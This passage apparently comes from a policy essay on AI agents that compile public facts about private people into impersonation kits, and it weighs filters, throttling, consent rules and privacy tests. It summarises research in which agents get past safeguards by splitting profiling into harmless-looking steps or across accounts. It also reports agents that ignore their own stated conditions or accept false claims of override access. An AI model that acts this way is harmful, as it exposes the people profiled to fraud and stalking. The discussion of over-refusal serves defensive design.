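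Saying that the birthday was public is therefore not enough. Martin and Nissenbaum's *Privacy of Public Data* argues that the type of information is only one of several things that shape what people expect. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) applies the same idea to AI systems that remember what users tell them. It argues that privacy depends partly on whether information moved legitimately from one setting to another, even if the system was entitled to hold it.

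Many people seem to share this intuition. Munson et al., in *Sunlight or sunburn*, surveyed 134 US residents about public records of campaign donations and property sales. Respondents understood why the records were public but worried about how easily anyone could look them up online.

Contextual integrity explains what is wrong with a file on Dana better than it guides an agent's decisions. A reporter who connects a minister's votes to his brother's company also moves facts out of their original setting, but most readers would welcome the reporting. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that the relevant settings and norms may be hard to identify in advance, because one instruction can send an agent across many services. Researchers disagree about whether to adapt the theory to agents or discard it.

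*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tests whether agents respect these norms when they have access to a user's email and calendar. It checks whether an agent discloses the user's information in the wrong place, but not whether it gathers facts about a stranger.

### The defence of obscurity

Hartzog and Stutzman argue that obscurity is a normal and valuable condition of social life. They cite research suggesting that people can maintain only about 150 relationships, so most encounters are between strangers who can't make much sense of each other. This obscurity protects people and lets them talk more freely. Hartzog and Selinger (2026), in *On the Right to Obscurity*, add that it lets people choose whom to confide in, and lets them protest without ending up in a government database. They want a legal right to obscurity.

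Hartzog and Stutzman treat obscurity as a matter of degree, so their argument fits slowing down requests better than refusing them. They suggest that a court could order a website to make information harder to find instead of removing it. They also propose a "duty to maintain obscurity", under which people could pass information on if they kept it about as obscure as they found it. An agent that followed this duty could show Dana's advice about knee injuries to another runner, but it wouldn't attach her name.

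Obscurity also helps people hide their past from those they might hurt. A man with convictions for assault benefits when his next girlfriend can't find them, and a landlord whom former tenants have repeatedly sued benefits when new applicants can't find the lawsuits.

### Facts that anyone may read

CSPRA (2026), a coalition that campaigns for access to US public records, holds that data already considered public "does not have privacy implications". On this view, if anyone may read each page about Dana, a tool that reads them all for a user does not reduce her privacy. A company that decides which lawfully available facts its users may connect would also have considerable power over what they can find out.

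But CSPRA also points out that public records laws restrict access to some records and limit who may use others and for what purpose. Those limits make sense only if it matters who uses a public record and why. Sherman, who wants chatbot companies to stop helping people find private addresses, adds that a paper record in a government building is much harder to get than a data broker's page.

The worry about companies' power is harder to answer, especially if a few developers supply most of the agents people use. That worry is a reason to prefer throttling to refusal, because people can still get the facts.

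### People with good reasons to ask

Many lawful services depend on compiled facts. CSPRA's examples include insurance, credit, housing, car recalls and child support collection. The *Data Broker White Paper* (2024) from SIIA, a trade association for the information industry, says police use data brokers to find suspects, victims and witnesses. Individuals also have good reasons to compile facts about someone, but their requests can look much like an impostor's.

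| User | Facts the user needs joined | Overlap with an impersonation kit |
|---|---|---|
| Journalist investigating an official | Companies, relatives, property | Relatives and addresses |
| Fraud investigator | A claimant's names, addresses and accounts | Most of it |
| Person checking a date | Photographs, job, court records | Photographs and job |
| Tenant checking a landlord | Property records, lawsuits, other business names | Little beyond an address |
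| Genealogist | Birth dates, maiden names, relatives | Common answers to security questions |
| Person auditing her own exposure | Everything a stranger could find | All of it |

The last user wants the same information as an impostor, but she can put it to good use. When Chen and colleagues showed their 30 volunteers what the agent had found, 75% discovered information that somebody had published without their consent. The researchers helped some of them file deletion requests, and publishers removed the original pages and later copies. If agents had to refuse all requests for profiles, these discoveries and removals would have been prevented too.

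A developer can accommodate several of these users without answering every request. Someone auditing herself can prove who she is. A tenant needs to know about the landlord's lawsuits but not his children's names, and much of genealogists' work concerns people who have died. The person vetting a date is the hardest case, because she usually can't prove her reason, the man she is asking about is a private person, and a stalker could send the same request.

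Refusals would also favour people who can pay. Compiling a profile by hand would cost the $300 assumed earlier, and a professional would charge much more. A company checking a business partner can afford this, but a tenant probably can't. Cheap access also helps stalkers, so it isn't good in itself. But paying doesn't prove good intentions, since Amy Boyer's killer paid for the information he used to find her. Throttling is fairer to people who can't pay because it mostly just makes users wait.

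### The same facts from somewhere else

A refusal may only send the user elsewhere. Gemini and ChatGPT pointed Sherman to people-search sites after refusing to provide an address. Two of the five strongest set-ups that Wen and Li tested used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Wen and Li conclude that we can't assume a provider's safeguards will carry over to such models. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about blocking misuse even on a developer's own service, because each step of their attack looks harmless on its own.

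Partial protection can be worth having. An essay from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society defends a California law that lets minors delete things they posted online. Critics said the law would fail because it doesn't cover copies that other people have reposted, but the essay argues that it still makes embarrassing posts harder to find, which is often sufficient.

How well this reply works for AI agents depends on who is asking. Suppose it costs a criminal group $10,000 to set up an open-weight model with search tools. Across 10,000 targets, that is $1 each, so a refusal will hardly hinder the group. A curious neighbour won't spend $10,000 to read about Dana. He might try a people-search site instead, but it probably won't connect her to the running forum or work out her date of birth. A former partner who only wants her address can probably get it from such a site for a few dollars.

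### How often would a filter be right?

A developer that tries to refuse only suspicious requests can end up blocking mostly legitimate ones when malicious requests are rare. Suppose users make 1,000,000 requests about people, 1,000 of them malicious, and a filter catches 90% of the malicious requests but wrongly stops 5% of the others. It would block 900 malicious requests and 49,950 legitimate ones, so only 1.8% of the blocked requests would be malicious.

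Most of the filter's blocks would be wrong mainly because so few requests are malicious. Even if it caught 99% of malicious requests, only 1.9% of its blocks would be correct. Blocking fewer legitimate requests helps much more. If the filter blocked 0.5% of legitimate requests, 15% of its blocks would be correct, and at 0.1% the figure would be 47%. It would have to block fewer than about 0.09% of legitimate requests, or one in 1,100, for most of its blocks to be correct.

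These figures are invented, and the true share of malicious requests is unclear. The 90% catch rate may be too high. Chen and colleagues instructed four models to refuse privacy-related tasks and tested them on the separate stages of their profiling agent. Three refused nothing, and GPT-4o refused 6.9% of the requests at one stage.

Wen and Li had more success when they told models not to identify people. Across 12 set-ups, the models named the right person in an average of 21.6% of interviews, down from 75.1%. Two set-ups stopped naming people entirely, but Llama 4 Maverick named slightly more than before. When the models withheld the name, they had already found it in 37% of cases and still described the person in some detail in 58%. A developer that counted only the names in the answers would overestimate how much the instruction protected people.

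### When to throttle, when to refuse and when to do neither

A filter may still be worth using when most of the requests it blocks are legitimate, because a mistaken block may only slightly inconvenience a legitimate user, while a malicious request may do great harm. Let *B* be the number of legitimate requests the filter blocks for each malicious one, which is 55.5 in the first example. Let *H* be the average harm a malicious request would do if the agent answered it.

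Suppose a refusal costs a legitimate user $5, or half an hour of searching by hand at $10 an hour, and a short delay or an extra question costs 50 cents. Suppose too that half of the malicious users who meet a refusal give up, along with a quarter of those who meet a throttle. The rest get what they want anyway. Throttling the flagged requests is then better than doing nothing if

*H* > *B* × 0.50 / 0.25,

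and refusing them is better than throttling if

*H* > *B* × (5 − 0.50) / (0.50 − 0.25).

In the first example, the developer should leave the requests alone if the average harm is below $111, throttle them if it is between $111 and $999, and refuse them if it is above $999. The table shows how these thresholds move when one assumption changes.

| Change from the first example | Blocks that are right | Throttle if harm exceeds | Refuse if harm exceeds |
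|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | $111 | $999 |
| Filter wrongly stops 0.5% | 15% | $11 | $100 |
| Filter wrongly stops 0.1% | 47% | $2 | $20 |
| 1 request in 100 is malicious | 15% | $11 | $99 |
| Only 4% give up when refused, and 2% when throttled | 1.8% | $1,388 | $12,488 |

The fraud attempts on Dana in the earlier example brought in $20 on average. If her losses are about the same, neither refusal nor throttling is worthwhile with the first filter. The average identity theft complaint to the FBI involved a loss of about $5,900, so if one attempt in ten succeeded, the average harm would be about $590 and throttling would be the best choice. If a request had even a one-in-1,000 chance of leading to a killing, refusal would be best as long as a life is valued at more than $1 million.

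The same filter can therefore justify different responses to different requests. Developers do better to look for signs of serious harm, such as a request for a private person's home address and daily routine, than to treat every question about a person alike. Malicious requests are probably more common among those that show such signs, so each refusal is more likely to be right.

In the last row, nearly everyone can go elsewhere. The filter is as accurate as before, but it now provides very little protection in return for its mistakes. Neither throttling nor refusing is worthwhile unless the harm is extreme.

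A daily cap on profiles can slow down impersonators without a filter to identify them. If an agent profiles at most 20 people a day per user, someone looking up a person before a date won't reach the limit, while an impostor working through 2,000 teachers in Dana's city would need 100 days. Delaying each request would be much less useful, since an agent can wait for 2,000 requests at once. Recruiters and fraud investigators would exceed the cap, but as businesses they can identify themselves to get a higher one.

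A cap would not stop the former partner, who wants only one file. It works best against people who want thousands, but they also have the most reason to switch to an open-weight model. So a cap would probably deter small-time fraudsters more than organised groups.

### Restricting imitation instead

A developer could let its agent compile facts fairly freely and be stricter when a user asks it to imitate someone, because the user's purpose is usually clearer at that stage. A request for facts about Dana may well be innocent, but it is much harder to think of an innocent reason to ask for a message in Dana's voice telling her sister that she has lost her bank card.

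If malicious requests are more common at this stage, a larger share of the requests the same filter blocks will be malicious. Suppose 10,000 users ask to imitate a real person and one in 20 is malicious. A filter that catches 90% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 5% of legitimate ones would block 450 malicious requests and 475 legitimate ones, so 49% of its blocks would be correct.

Consent is also easier to check for voice cloning. A service can ask the speaker to read out a new sentence, which a woman losing her voice to illness can do while she can still speak. But nobody expects a journalist to get a minister's consent before compiling a list of his business interests. A consent rule for voice cloning would need an exception for satire, though satirists usually want the audience to know that the voice is fake.

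Developers' rules already restrict deceptive imitation more consistently than the joining of public facts. According to ConductAtlas, Anthropic also forbids using its models' output to convince people that they are talking to a human when they aren't. The known cases give some support to this emphasis, since impostors seem to have relied more on an imitated voice and a plausible story than on a detailed file of personal facts.

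Restricting imitation would help most with the call to Dana's sister. It would help little with the call to Dana's bank, which may not require a clone, and it would not hinder a former partner trying to find out where Dana lives, because he has no need to imitate anyone. An agent can make his search harder only while he is still collecting facts.

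## How could a rule on compiling personal facts be written?

A developer that wants to stop its agent from compiling impersonation kits has to decide whose facts the agent should count, when the agent should stop and what it should do next. The rule in this section is an example with invented points and thresholds, not any developer's policy. It covers one conversation with one agent.

### Whom the rule protects and what it counts

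The rule protects living private persons. Whether someone counts as private depends on the information sought, so the rule can protect a person on one subject and not on another. For example, an official who runs a city's schools has to accept questions about contracts with his brother's company, but not about his daughter's walk to school. The rule doesn't restrict most genealogical work because it covers only living people.

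The agent counts facts, not pages, so five websites that repeat Dana's job title add only one fact. It also counts what it infers, such as her date of birth, and what the user supplies. Otherwise a user could paste in half of the facts needed to impersonate Dana and ask the agent to find the rest.

Three kinds of fact matter most to an impostor:

- **Likeness material** is a recording of someone's voice or a sample of their writing.
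- **Check facts** are those that institutions ask for, such as a birth date, a former address or an old school.
- **Contact facts** are the names and details of people who know the person, such as a sister or colleagues.

The rule doesn't treat portraits as likeness material, although they can also help an impostor. Many schools show each teacher's portrait next to colleagues' names, so if portraits counted, a single staff page would trigger the combination rule described below. Leaving portraits out makes the rule weaker against video clones.

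### A list, a score or a combination

The simplest design is a list of facts about a private person that the agent won't give out. It might include home addresses, personal phone numbers, birth dates, health and financial details, and anything about children. A list is easy to check and applies from the first fact requested. But it would let a stranger get Dana's podcast, her old school and her sister's first name, which could be enough for an impersonation call to her sister. Chen and colleagues similarly criticize existing safeguards, which often block particular pieces of personal information but miss what an agent builds up from harmless ones. A longer list could cover old schools and recordings, but then the agent couldn't tell a parent where Dana studied.

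A running score gives each fact some points and acts when the total reaches a threshold. Suppose the agent acts at 10 points and uses these values:

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| A job, qualification, race result, business or lawsuit | 1 |
| A relative, portrait, recording or contact detail | 2 |
| A birth date, a home address (current or former) or a link to a pseudonymous account | 4 |

The public facts about Dana add up to 24 points, so a request for all of them would easily reach the threshold. But if a stranger asked only for a recording of her voice, her birth date and her sister's name, the request would total just 8 points, and those three facts may be the most useful to an impersonator.

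Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues (2026) built a score of this kind for photographs in *Rethinking Visual Privacy*. They sort 22 attributes into four levels. Attributes in the top level identify a person on their own, such as a recognisable face or a passport number, and are worth 330 points each. The second level contains names and sensitive facts such as medical conditions, worth 30 points each. The third contains facts that become risky in combination, such as age and occupation, worth 5 points each. The last contains mostly harmless context, such as belongings, worth 1 point each. The researchers chose these weights so that a single attribute always outweighs everything in the levels below it combined.

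That works poorly for impersonation kits, though it may suit photographs, where a face often matters more than anything else in the picture. Dana's staff portrait alone would put her file in the highest band, and adding her birth date and job would hardly change the score. A score for kits needs to be one in which several small facts can outweigh one large one.

The score also depends on labels that people and models don't always agree on. When 17 people labelled a sample of 65 images, they agreed 94.5% of the time on second-level attributes but 80% of the time on third-level ones. AI models agreed with people, and with each other, only 57% to 59% of the time on the third level. The score would therefore be least reliable for third-level attributes, which matter mainly in combination.

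Slobogin faced a similar choice when he drafted his statute on police surveillance. He had earlier proposed grading records by how private they are, but he used time limits in the statute because the grades were too hard to settle. An American Bar Association project he worked on needed four criteria to sort records into four levels of privacy.

A combination rule applies when likeness material about a private person is combined with a check fact or a contact fact, regardless of the total number of facts. It catches the stranger who wants Dana's voice, birth date and sister's name, but also a conference organiser who wants a link to one of her talks and a short biography that names her university. It misses a kit for deceiving the bank clerk, who has never heard Dana and asks only for the answers to three questions.

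### Three questions for an agent

The three tests that Kerr found in *Maynard* and *Jones* can each become a question for an agent to ask before it answers.

Judge Ginsburg's test concerned the chance that a stranger would observe the whole. The agent could instead check whether any single page already shows the facts together, which it can usually tell from its own search record. The local newspaper names both Dana's old school and her university, so repeating them together creates no new combination, but no page links her name to her birth date. This test would also keep protecting Dana as more people use agents and strangers become more likely to see the whole.

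Justice Alito's test concerned surprise, so the agent could ask whether Dana would expect someone in the user's position to know this. That question is harder to answer, because the agent must guess both who the user is and what Dana expects. She would expect a parent to know her job and another runner to know about her knee, but the agent may not know which of them is asking.

A rule could draw on Justice Sotomayor's test, which concerned power, by having the agent ask what the user could do to Dana with the whole answer that they couldn't do with the separate facts. This question comes closest to the harm, and the combination rule is a rough way of answering it. But an agent that is free to imagine misuse can find some in almost any request.

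An experiment with teams of agents gives an idea of the downside of that suspicion. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) gave each agent a table with part of the information. One table might link customer numbers to names, and another the same numbers to purchases. A questioner then tried to combine the agents' answers. The researchers wrote 119 scenarios and tested each with both a sensitive and a harmless inference.

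| Defence | Sensitive queries blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 31% to 39% for two of the three models | 64% to 76% |
| Each agent guesses the questioner's aims | 89% to 97% | 53% to 62% |
| Agents pool their records, and any one of them can block an answer | 86% to 90% | 66% to 70% |

Guessing at users' motives blocked most sensitive queries but also disrupted many harmless tasks. Pooling the records blocked nearly as many sensitive queries and disrupted harmless tasks less. However, the defence that pooled records also added a vote, so the comparison isn't clean, and the facts came from invented tables, not the web. The result still gives some support to a rule based on what the agent has already revealed rather than a guess about the user's character.

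### Five responses

A developer could adapt Slobogin's proportionality principle for police, so that the agent requires more justification from the user as the risk to the person being researched rises.

| Response | When the agent uses it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | The facts bear on a public role, or carry little risk together | Where Dana trained as a teacher |
| Narrow the answer | The request is wider than the stated need | A parent who asks about her teaching gets her qualifications but nothing about the twins |
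| Ask for purpose or consent | The answer would join risky kinds of fact and the need is unclear | Her podcast together with her sister's name |
| Throttle | The user wants files on many private people | Every teacher in the city |
| Refuse | Serious harm is likely, or the agent would have to imitate her | Her home address together with the times she goes running |

The parallel with police is imperfect because an officer has to show evidence to a judge, while a user only has to type a plausible reason. Asking for a purpose will stop few determined liars, but it lets an honest user explain a request that looks odd, and the agent can then limit its answer to what that purpose requires.

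Narrowing may be the hardest response to get right, though it sounds like the mildest. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) lists unsolved problems of data minimisation, including how to work out what data a task requires when it is described in ordinary language. A tenant who asks whether a landlord is "trustworthy" might need to know about the landlord's lawsuits, his other business names or the repair history of his buildings. The paper describes AirGapAgent, a system that protects the user's own data by giving an agent only what it needs for a task. A similar filter to protect Dana would have to work on pages the agent has not yet found.

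An agent may also set a condition and then ignore it. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tests agents with access to tools. In one of its examples, the model stated a condition for looking up a client's sensitive financial profile, then looked it up anyway. In another, the user claimed to be a senior physician with override access, and the model retrieved a restricted patient record without asking for proof. Asking a stranger why he wants Dana's details doesn't protect her if the agent starts the search before he replies.

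For this reason, a developer might do better to enforce the rule with ordinary software than with instructions to the model. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tested 17 open-weight models as personal agents that had to follow their users' consent rules while platforms pressed them for data. A simple rule-based agent did better than the models, and giving them a checklist or a firewall closed only a small part of the gap. These agents were protecting their own users, so the result may not apply to people like Dana. But the idea would be easy to try. A model would label each fact as likeness material, a check fact or a contact fact, and a few lines of code would determine when the agent must stop.

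The agent would need to run that check twice, once before it searches and again after the search, before it answers. In *PrivacyFlow* (2026), an agent examines the planned movement of information before it acts. That first check can catch a request for Dana's voice and birth date, but a vague request may look harmless until the search turns up her forum account.

### A bright line for imitation

The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Chatrie* didn't depend on the amount of data, which suggests a simpler rule. A developer could forbid its agent to imitate a private person without that person's consent, however little material the imitation needs.

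The experiments on voice clones give a more practical reason for such a line. Strangers often accepted clones made from about 12 seconds of speech, so any minimum amount a developer chose would probably allow some convincing fakes.

A bright-line rule also lets the agent decide early. The Supreme Court repeated an old principle that a search "is good or bad when it starts", whatever police find. An agent can usually recognise a request to write as Dana before it collects anything, but it may need to see the search results before it can apply the combination rule.

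The developer has to define imitation and consent. Imitation should include any message that falsely claims to come from Dana, even if it sounds nothing like her, because her staff may act on the name alone. It shouldn't include a letter addressed to her. Consent has to come from Dana, and a user's assurance that she won't mind isn't enough. A school secretary who drafts Dana's newsletters would need her to confirm the arrangement once. A colleague writing a spoof for her leaving party would also have to ask her, which would ruin the surprise, so a developer might allow obvious parody if it is labelled.

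### Five requests

The table applies each design by itself to five requests, without exempting anyone. The reporter wants the career of the official who runs the city's schools, including four past jobs, three qualifications and three companies. The tenant wants two business names, three lawsuits and an address for legal papers, which is also the landlord's home.

| Request | Suitable outcome | List | Running score | Combination rule | Bright line |
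|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter checking a school official's record | Answer | Answers | Stops at 10 points | Answers | Answers |
| Tenant checking a landlord | Answer, but only about the letting business | Withholds the address | Answers at 9 points | Answers | Answers |
| Dana auditing herself | Answer once she proves who she is | Withholds part | Stops | Stops | Answers |
| Stranger who wants "everything" on Dana | Ask why, then narrow or refuse | Withholds part, but gives her voice and old school | Stops | Stops | Answers in full |
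| Message in Dana's voice to her staff | Refuse without her consent | Writes it | Writes it at 5 points | Stops only if it also has to find facts about her staff | Refuses |

The list gives some wrong results because it treats a fact the same way for every user. A landlord's home address is private in most conversations, but it is the only address this tenant can use.

The score depends on how long a file is rather than how dangerous it is. The reporter reaches the threshold with ten dull facts about a career, while the message to Dana's staff needs only her job, a recording and some email addresses. In the tenant's case, one more lawsuit would bring the total to 10 points, so the agent would perversely protect landlords with worse records from their tenants.

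The combination rule works for the reporter and the tenant because neither wants a voice or writing sample, though the agent would stop if the reporter also asked for recordings of the official's speeches. The rule fails more seriously with the message to Dana's staff. If the user already has the staff's addresses, the agent has no reason to look for contact facts, and if he supplies only the text of the message, the agent may have nothing to combine.

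The bright-line rule gives the right or nearly right result for four of the five requests, but partly because only one of them involves imitation. It would let the stranger collect everything needed for the clone and then make it with a different tool.

Using the combination rule and the bright line together corrects most of these errors. A developer would still need some exemptions and a few extra triggers for kits and dangers that involve no imitation.

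### Exemptions and appeals

Dana should be able to see everything about herself, but an impostor could claim to be Dana. The agent can't test the claim by asking for her birth date or old school, because the impostor may already know them. A code sent to the work email address on her school's website would be better evidence. That check would fail if a former partner still had her password, so the developer could also require an identity document or a delay for the most sensitive facts.

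Organisations such as fraud investigators could get wider access by proving who they are and letting the developer keep a record of their searches. Reporters mostly wouldn't need this approval, because the rule doesn't cover facts that bear on an official's public role, which anyone can ask for without press credentials. Requiring reporters to get approval would be unfair to freelancers.

An exemption for emergencies would be riskier. Slobogin relaxes his limits when police reasonably believe a search will help avert a serious and specific danger. Police answer to courts and superiors for that belief, but a stalker could falsely tell an agent that someone's life was at risk. The agent could direct the user to the emergency services instead.

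When an agent refuses a request, it should tell the user what kind of fact it withheld and how to ask a person at the company to review the decision. The explanation has to be brief. If the agent says it can't share a birth date it found in Dana's posts on a running forum, it reveals that she posts there.

It is much harder for Dana to object when the agent reveals too much, because she doesn't know anyone asked. Slobogin suggests that police should sometimes notify the people they watch, partly because officers behave better when they know the person will find out. But if an agent notified everyone it looked up, a landlord would learn which tenant had been reading about his lawsuits. A register of people who want extra protection would avoid that problem, but it would need careful guarding because it would list people with something to fear.

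With these corrections, the illustrative rule would read as follows:

1. The agent counts facts about living people that have no bearing on a public role. It counts what it finds, what it infers and what the user supplies.
2. It pauses before it joins likeness material to a check fact or a contact fact, before it supplies a third check fact, and before it gives a home address.
3. When it pauses, it narrows the answer to the user's stated need. If the need is unclear, it asks for a purpose or for the person's consent, and waits for the reply.
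4. It profiles at most 20 private people a day for each user.
5. It refuses to give a home address together with someone's daily routine, or to imitate a private person without that person's consent.
6. Users who prove their identity can see facts about themselves, and approved organisations can get higher limits.
7. Anyone who meets a refusal can ask a person to review it.

The second step uses the third check fact as its threshold because the bank clerk in the example asks three questions. That threshold would fail if a bank asked only two. The clause would also make the agent pause when someone is building a family tree of living relatives, though a short explanation from that person should be enough for it to continue.

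### Testing what an impostor can still get

The most important test is whether a user can still obtain a working kit, and the number of facts the rule removes is a poor measure of that. Suppose a rule removes half of the facts about Dana at random. If a clerk asks for three particular check facts, all three would survive 12.5% of the time. If the clerk accepts any three out of six, at least three would survive about 66% of the time. The agent loses half of its facts in both cases, but the kit is about five times as likely to work in the second.

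A tester should therefore begin with an audience, such as the clerk, Dana's sister or a junior teacher who receives an email. The tester would write down what each might check, then measure how often the agent's answers would pass. Volunteers could confirm the facts about themselves, as they did for Chen and colleagues. A safer option is to invent people like Dana and plant pages about them on a private copy of the web, so a successful test doesn't produce a kit for impersonating a real person.

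An agent's tools also affect how often it refuses. When Chen and colleagues asked models to profile 30 computer scientists, Qwen3 Coder refused 97% of the requests without web search and none with it. Doubao 1.5 Pro's refusal rate fell from 70% to zero. The deep research mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro refused all 30 requests, but the same model refused only 3% when it ran inside the researchers' own agent, which found an average of 96 facts per person. The agent broke the work into small procedural steps, which the researchers think is why safeguards failed to stop it. A developer that tested only the chatbot, or only the model without search, would have greatly overestimated its safeguards.

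The wording of the test requests matters for a similar reason. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) notes that people can phrase surveillance requests as neutral technical work, such as writing code or analysing data. Classifiers trained on openly harmful language may miss such requests. A fair test of the rule would include a request to "merge these records and fill in the blanks" as well as a request for everything about Dana.

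### Testing how often legitimate requests fail

Safety researchers often sort answers into full refusals, partial refusals and compliance. *Self-CTRL* (2026) takes this scheme from an earlier benchmark, XSTest, and counts partial refusals as compliance because the model has engaged with the request. That would be misleading here, because a rule that narrows answers produces partial refusals by design. If a tenant gets the landlord's business names but not his lawsuits, the scheme would count a polite but useless answer as compliance. Testers also need to check whether users got the information they needed.

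*Self-CTRL* does include some useful borderline requests. In one, a person worried about their online footprint asks which services collect old addresses and phone numbers. A rule that blocked this request would make it harder for Dana to start her own audit.

Patil and colleagues pair each harmful request with a similar harmless one, which stops a developer from getting a good result by refusing everything. How well this works depends on how the tester combines the two results. Their balance score is probably an average of the rate at which harmless tasks succeed and the rate at which harmful ones are blocked. The best score, 79.8% for the defence in which agents pool their records, is higher than the share of harmless tasks that succeeded under that defence, which would be impossible if the score counted only scenarios in which both halves went well. With an average, an agent that blocked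 everything would still score 50%. *PrivAct* (2026), which reuses the 119 scenarios, describes a stricter measure under which the harmless query must succeed and the agent must fully block the matching sensitive one, so an agent that refused everything would score zero.

These test sets are also too small to show whether a rule is accurate enough for everyday use. In the earlier example with one malicious request in 1,000, most of a filter's blocks would be right only if it blocked fewer than about one in 1,100 legitimate requests. To show this with 95% confidence, a tester would need to run about 3,300 legitimate requests without a wrong block. A perfect result on 119 requests would show only that the error rate was probably below 2.5%.

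### Testing the added cost

A rule that people can sometimes get around can still help if it makes impersonation kits expensive enough. A tester could give a skilled person a fixed budget to assemble kits with the rule on and with it off, then compare the cost per complete kit.

If every attempt costs the $3 assumed earlier for a profile and the rule stops a share *b* of them, the average cost of a complete kit is

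$3 / (1 − *b*).

The impostor in the earlier example would make an average of $20 per attempt at fraud. If the impostor moves on to another target each time an attempt to compile a kit fails, the rule would have to stop more than 85% of those attempts to raise the cost of a kit above $20. At 80%, a kit would cost $15 and the fraud would still be profitable.

The tester should measure the burden on honest users in the same way, including the minutes they spend explaining themselves and the searches they give up on. A rule that adds $15 to the price of a kit and an hour to every tenant's search may not be worth having.

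### What existing benchmarks measure

Researchers published many privacy tests for agents in 2026, but most concern information the agent already holds. *AgentCIScope* (2026) and the benchmark that accompanies *PrivacyFlow*, for instance, apply contextual integrity to how agents handle information. The tests closest to the illustrative rule each cover part of the problem.

| Test | What it measures | What is missing for this rule |
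|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | How many facts an agent finds about a person, and how many are right | Whether the facts would satisfy a particular audience |
| Wen and Li | Whether an agent can name the person behind an interview | What it can compile once it has the name |
| Patil and colleagues | Whether agents block harmful combinations and allow harmless ones | Facts from the open web |
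| Goel and Gurevych | Whether a helpful agent reveals too much of its user's data | Facts about someone other than the user |
| *SovereignPA-Bench* | Whether an agent follows its user's consent rules | Consent from the person the user asks about |

None of them measures all three things the rule needs: the kits that people can still obtain, the legitimate requests that fail, and the added cost. A developer could build a test that measures all three from Chen and colleagues' method of checking facts with volunteers and Patil and colleagues' paired requests.

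Outsiders would need the developer's help to repeat a test of the rule. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* calls for regular independent audits with enough access to run large samples, and asks companies to disclose which version of a model the public is using. Without knowing the version, an auditor who finds that an agent has become more willing to profile people can't tell whether the developer changed the rule or the model.

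## Can such a rule work when the task is split up or taken elsewhere?

The illustrative rule covers one conversation with one agent. A person can ask about Dana in several conversations, from several accounts or through several companies' agents, and each request may look harmless even if the answers together make an impersonation kit. A developer can extend the rule only to requests it can connect, which requires keeping records of who has looked up whom.

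### Deciding which requests belong together

Footnote 9 of *Chatrie* raised the question of when separate police searches should count as one, and a developer has to answer the same question about requests from users it may know only by an email address. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a service that groups too few requests together can let a harmful task through in pieces, while one that groups too many mistakes unrelated users for one suspicious person and blocks them.

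Suppose a developer receives requests about Dana from three accounts on the same afternoon, one for her podcast, one for her old school and one for her sister's first name. The accounts might belong to a parent, a former classmate and a donor to her fundraising page, or all to one impostor. The requests are the same either way. Sun and colleagues prove that a service can't tell from the requests alone whether the answers end up with the same person, however well it understands each request.

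Safeguards that look at one session at a time therefore miss some misuse. *Magnet* (2026) argues that developers should track what a user has gradually obtained across sessions, and *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) extends monitoring for cybersecurity misuse to many accounts at once. But Sun and colleagues tested ten defences, and none reliably stopped split tasks when allowed to block at most 1% of legitimate requests for the same kinds of help. Their tests didn't involve profiling people, which may be even harder to police because ordinary users ask for the same facts as impostors.

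### An older version of the problem

Census agencies and hospitals have long wanted to release statistics without revealing any one person's record. *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (Denning and Schlorer, 1983) gives the example of an engineering department with only one female professor. Anyone who knows two harmless-looking totals, the salaries of all the professors and the salaries of the men, can find hers by subtraction. If ten professors earn $1,500,000 between them and the nine men earn $1,360,000 (invented figures), she earns $140,000.

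Refusing questions about small groups doesn't solve this. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that people can almost always work out the forbidden figures from permitted ones about larger groups.

A database can instead use query auditing, which means keeping a history of its answers and checking whether a new one, combined with the old ones, would expose somebody. One method that Denning and Schlorer describe can detect when the sums already released would isolate one person's exact salary. It doesn't catch close estimates, and a database with ten times as many people takes about a hundred times as much work to check. A cruder method is to refuse questions about groups that overlap too much. Once the database had released the total of everyone's salaries, it would have to refuse most other questions, making it useless for research.

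An AI agent would have more trouble keeping such a history, because the web has no fixed list of people and columns. Dwork points out in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* that even with databases, software can't always tell whether two differently worded questions ask for the same thing.

### When a refusal is an answer

In 2005, Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Kobbi Nissim pointed out that a query auditor's refusal can itself give away the secret. Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, gives the example of a database of three numbers. Someone learns that they add up to 15 and then asks for the largest. The auditor would answer if the largest were 7, because many combinations would still be possible. It refuses only if the answer would reveal a number for certain, which happens only when all three are 5, so the refusal reveals all of them.

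Kenthapadi and his co-authors proposed that the auditor decide without looking at the true answer, using only the questions and answers the questioner has already seen. The auditor would then refuse to give the largest number, whatever it was. The refusal would reveal nothing, but the auditor would also withhold some harmless answers.

This carries over to AI agents almost unchanged. An agent that tells a stranger it found Dana's home address but won't share it has confirmed that the address can be found. If the agent normally says when it finds no pseudonymous accounts, but declines to answer when asked about Dana, the stranger can infer that she probably has one.

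A developer can keep refusals from revealing what a search found by having the agent decide whether to refuse before it searches. For example, it could decline to look for any private person's pseudonymous accounts, in the same words each time. The combination rule is harder to apply this way, because the agent may not know which facts it would be joining until it sees the results. The developer then has to accept either some refusals that reveal a little or an agent that refuses more often than it needs to.

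### Adding up small losses

Differential privacy, which Dwork helped to develop, measures how much an answer reveals. It limits how far one person's data can change the probability of any result. If that limit is a factor of *e*^ε, the privacy loss is at most ε. NIST, the US standards agency, says that large technology companies and the Census Bureau have used the method successfully.

Dwork illustrates it with a survey technique based on coin tosses. Suppose a union asks teachers whether they have applied for a job elsewhere. Each teacher tosses a coin in private. On tails she tells the truth, and on heads she tosses again and answers yes or no according to the second toss. A teacher who has applied says yes three-quarters of the time, and one who hasn't says yes a quarter of the time. A single yes is three times as likely from someone who has applied, so the privacy loss is ln 3, or about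 1.1.

If the union repeats the question and Dana tosses new coins each time, the ratios multiply and the losses add up. The last column assumes the union initially thought there was a 50% chance she had applied.

| Times Dana has said yes | Ratio | Privacy loss | Chance that she has applied |
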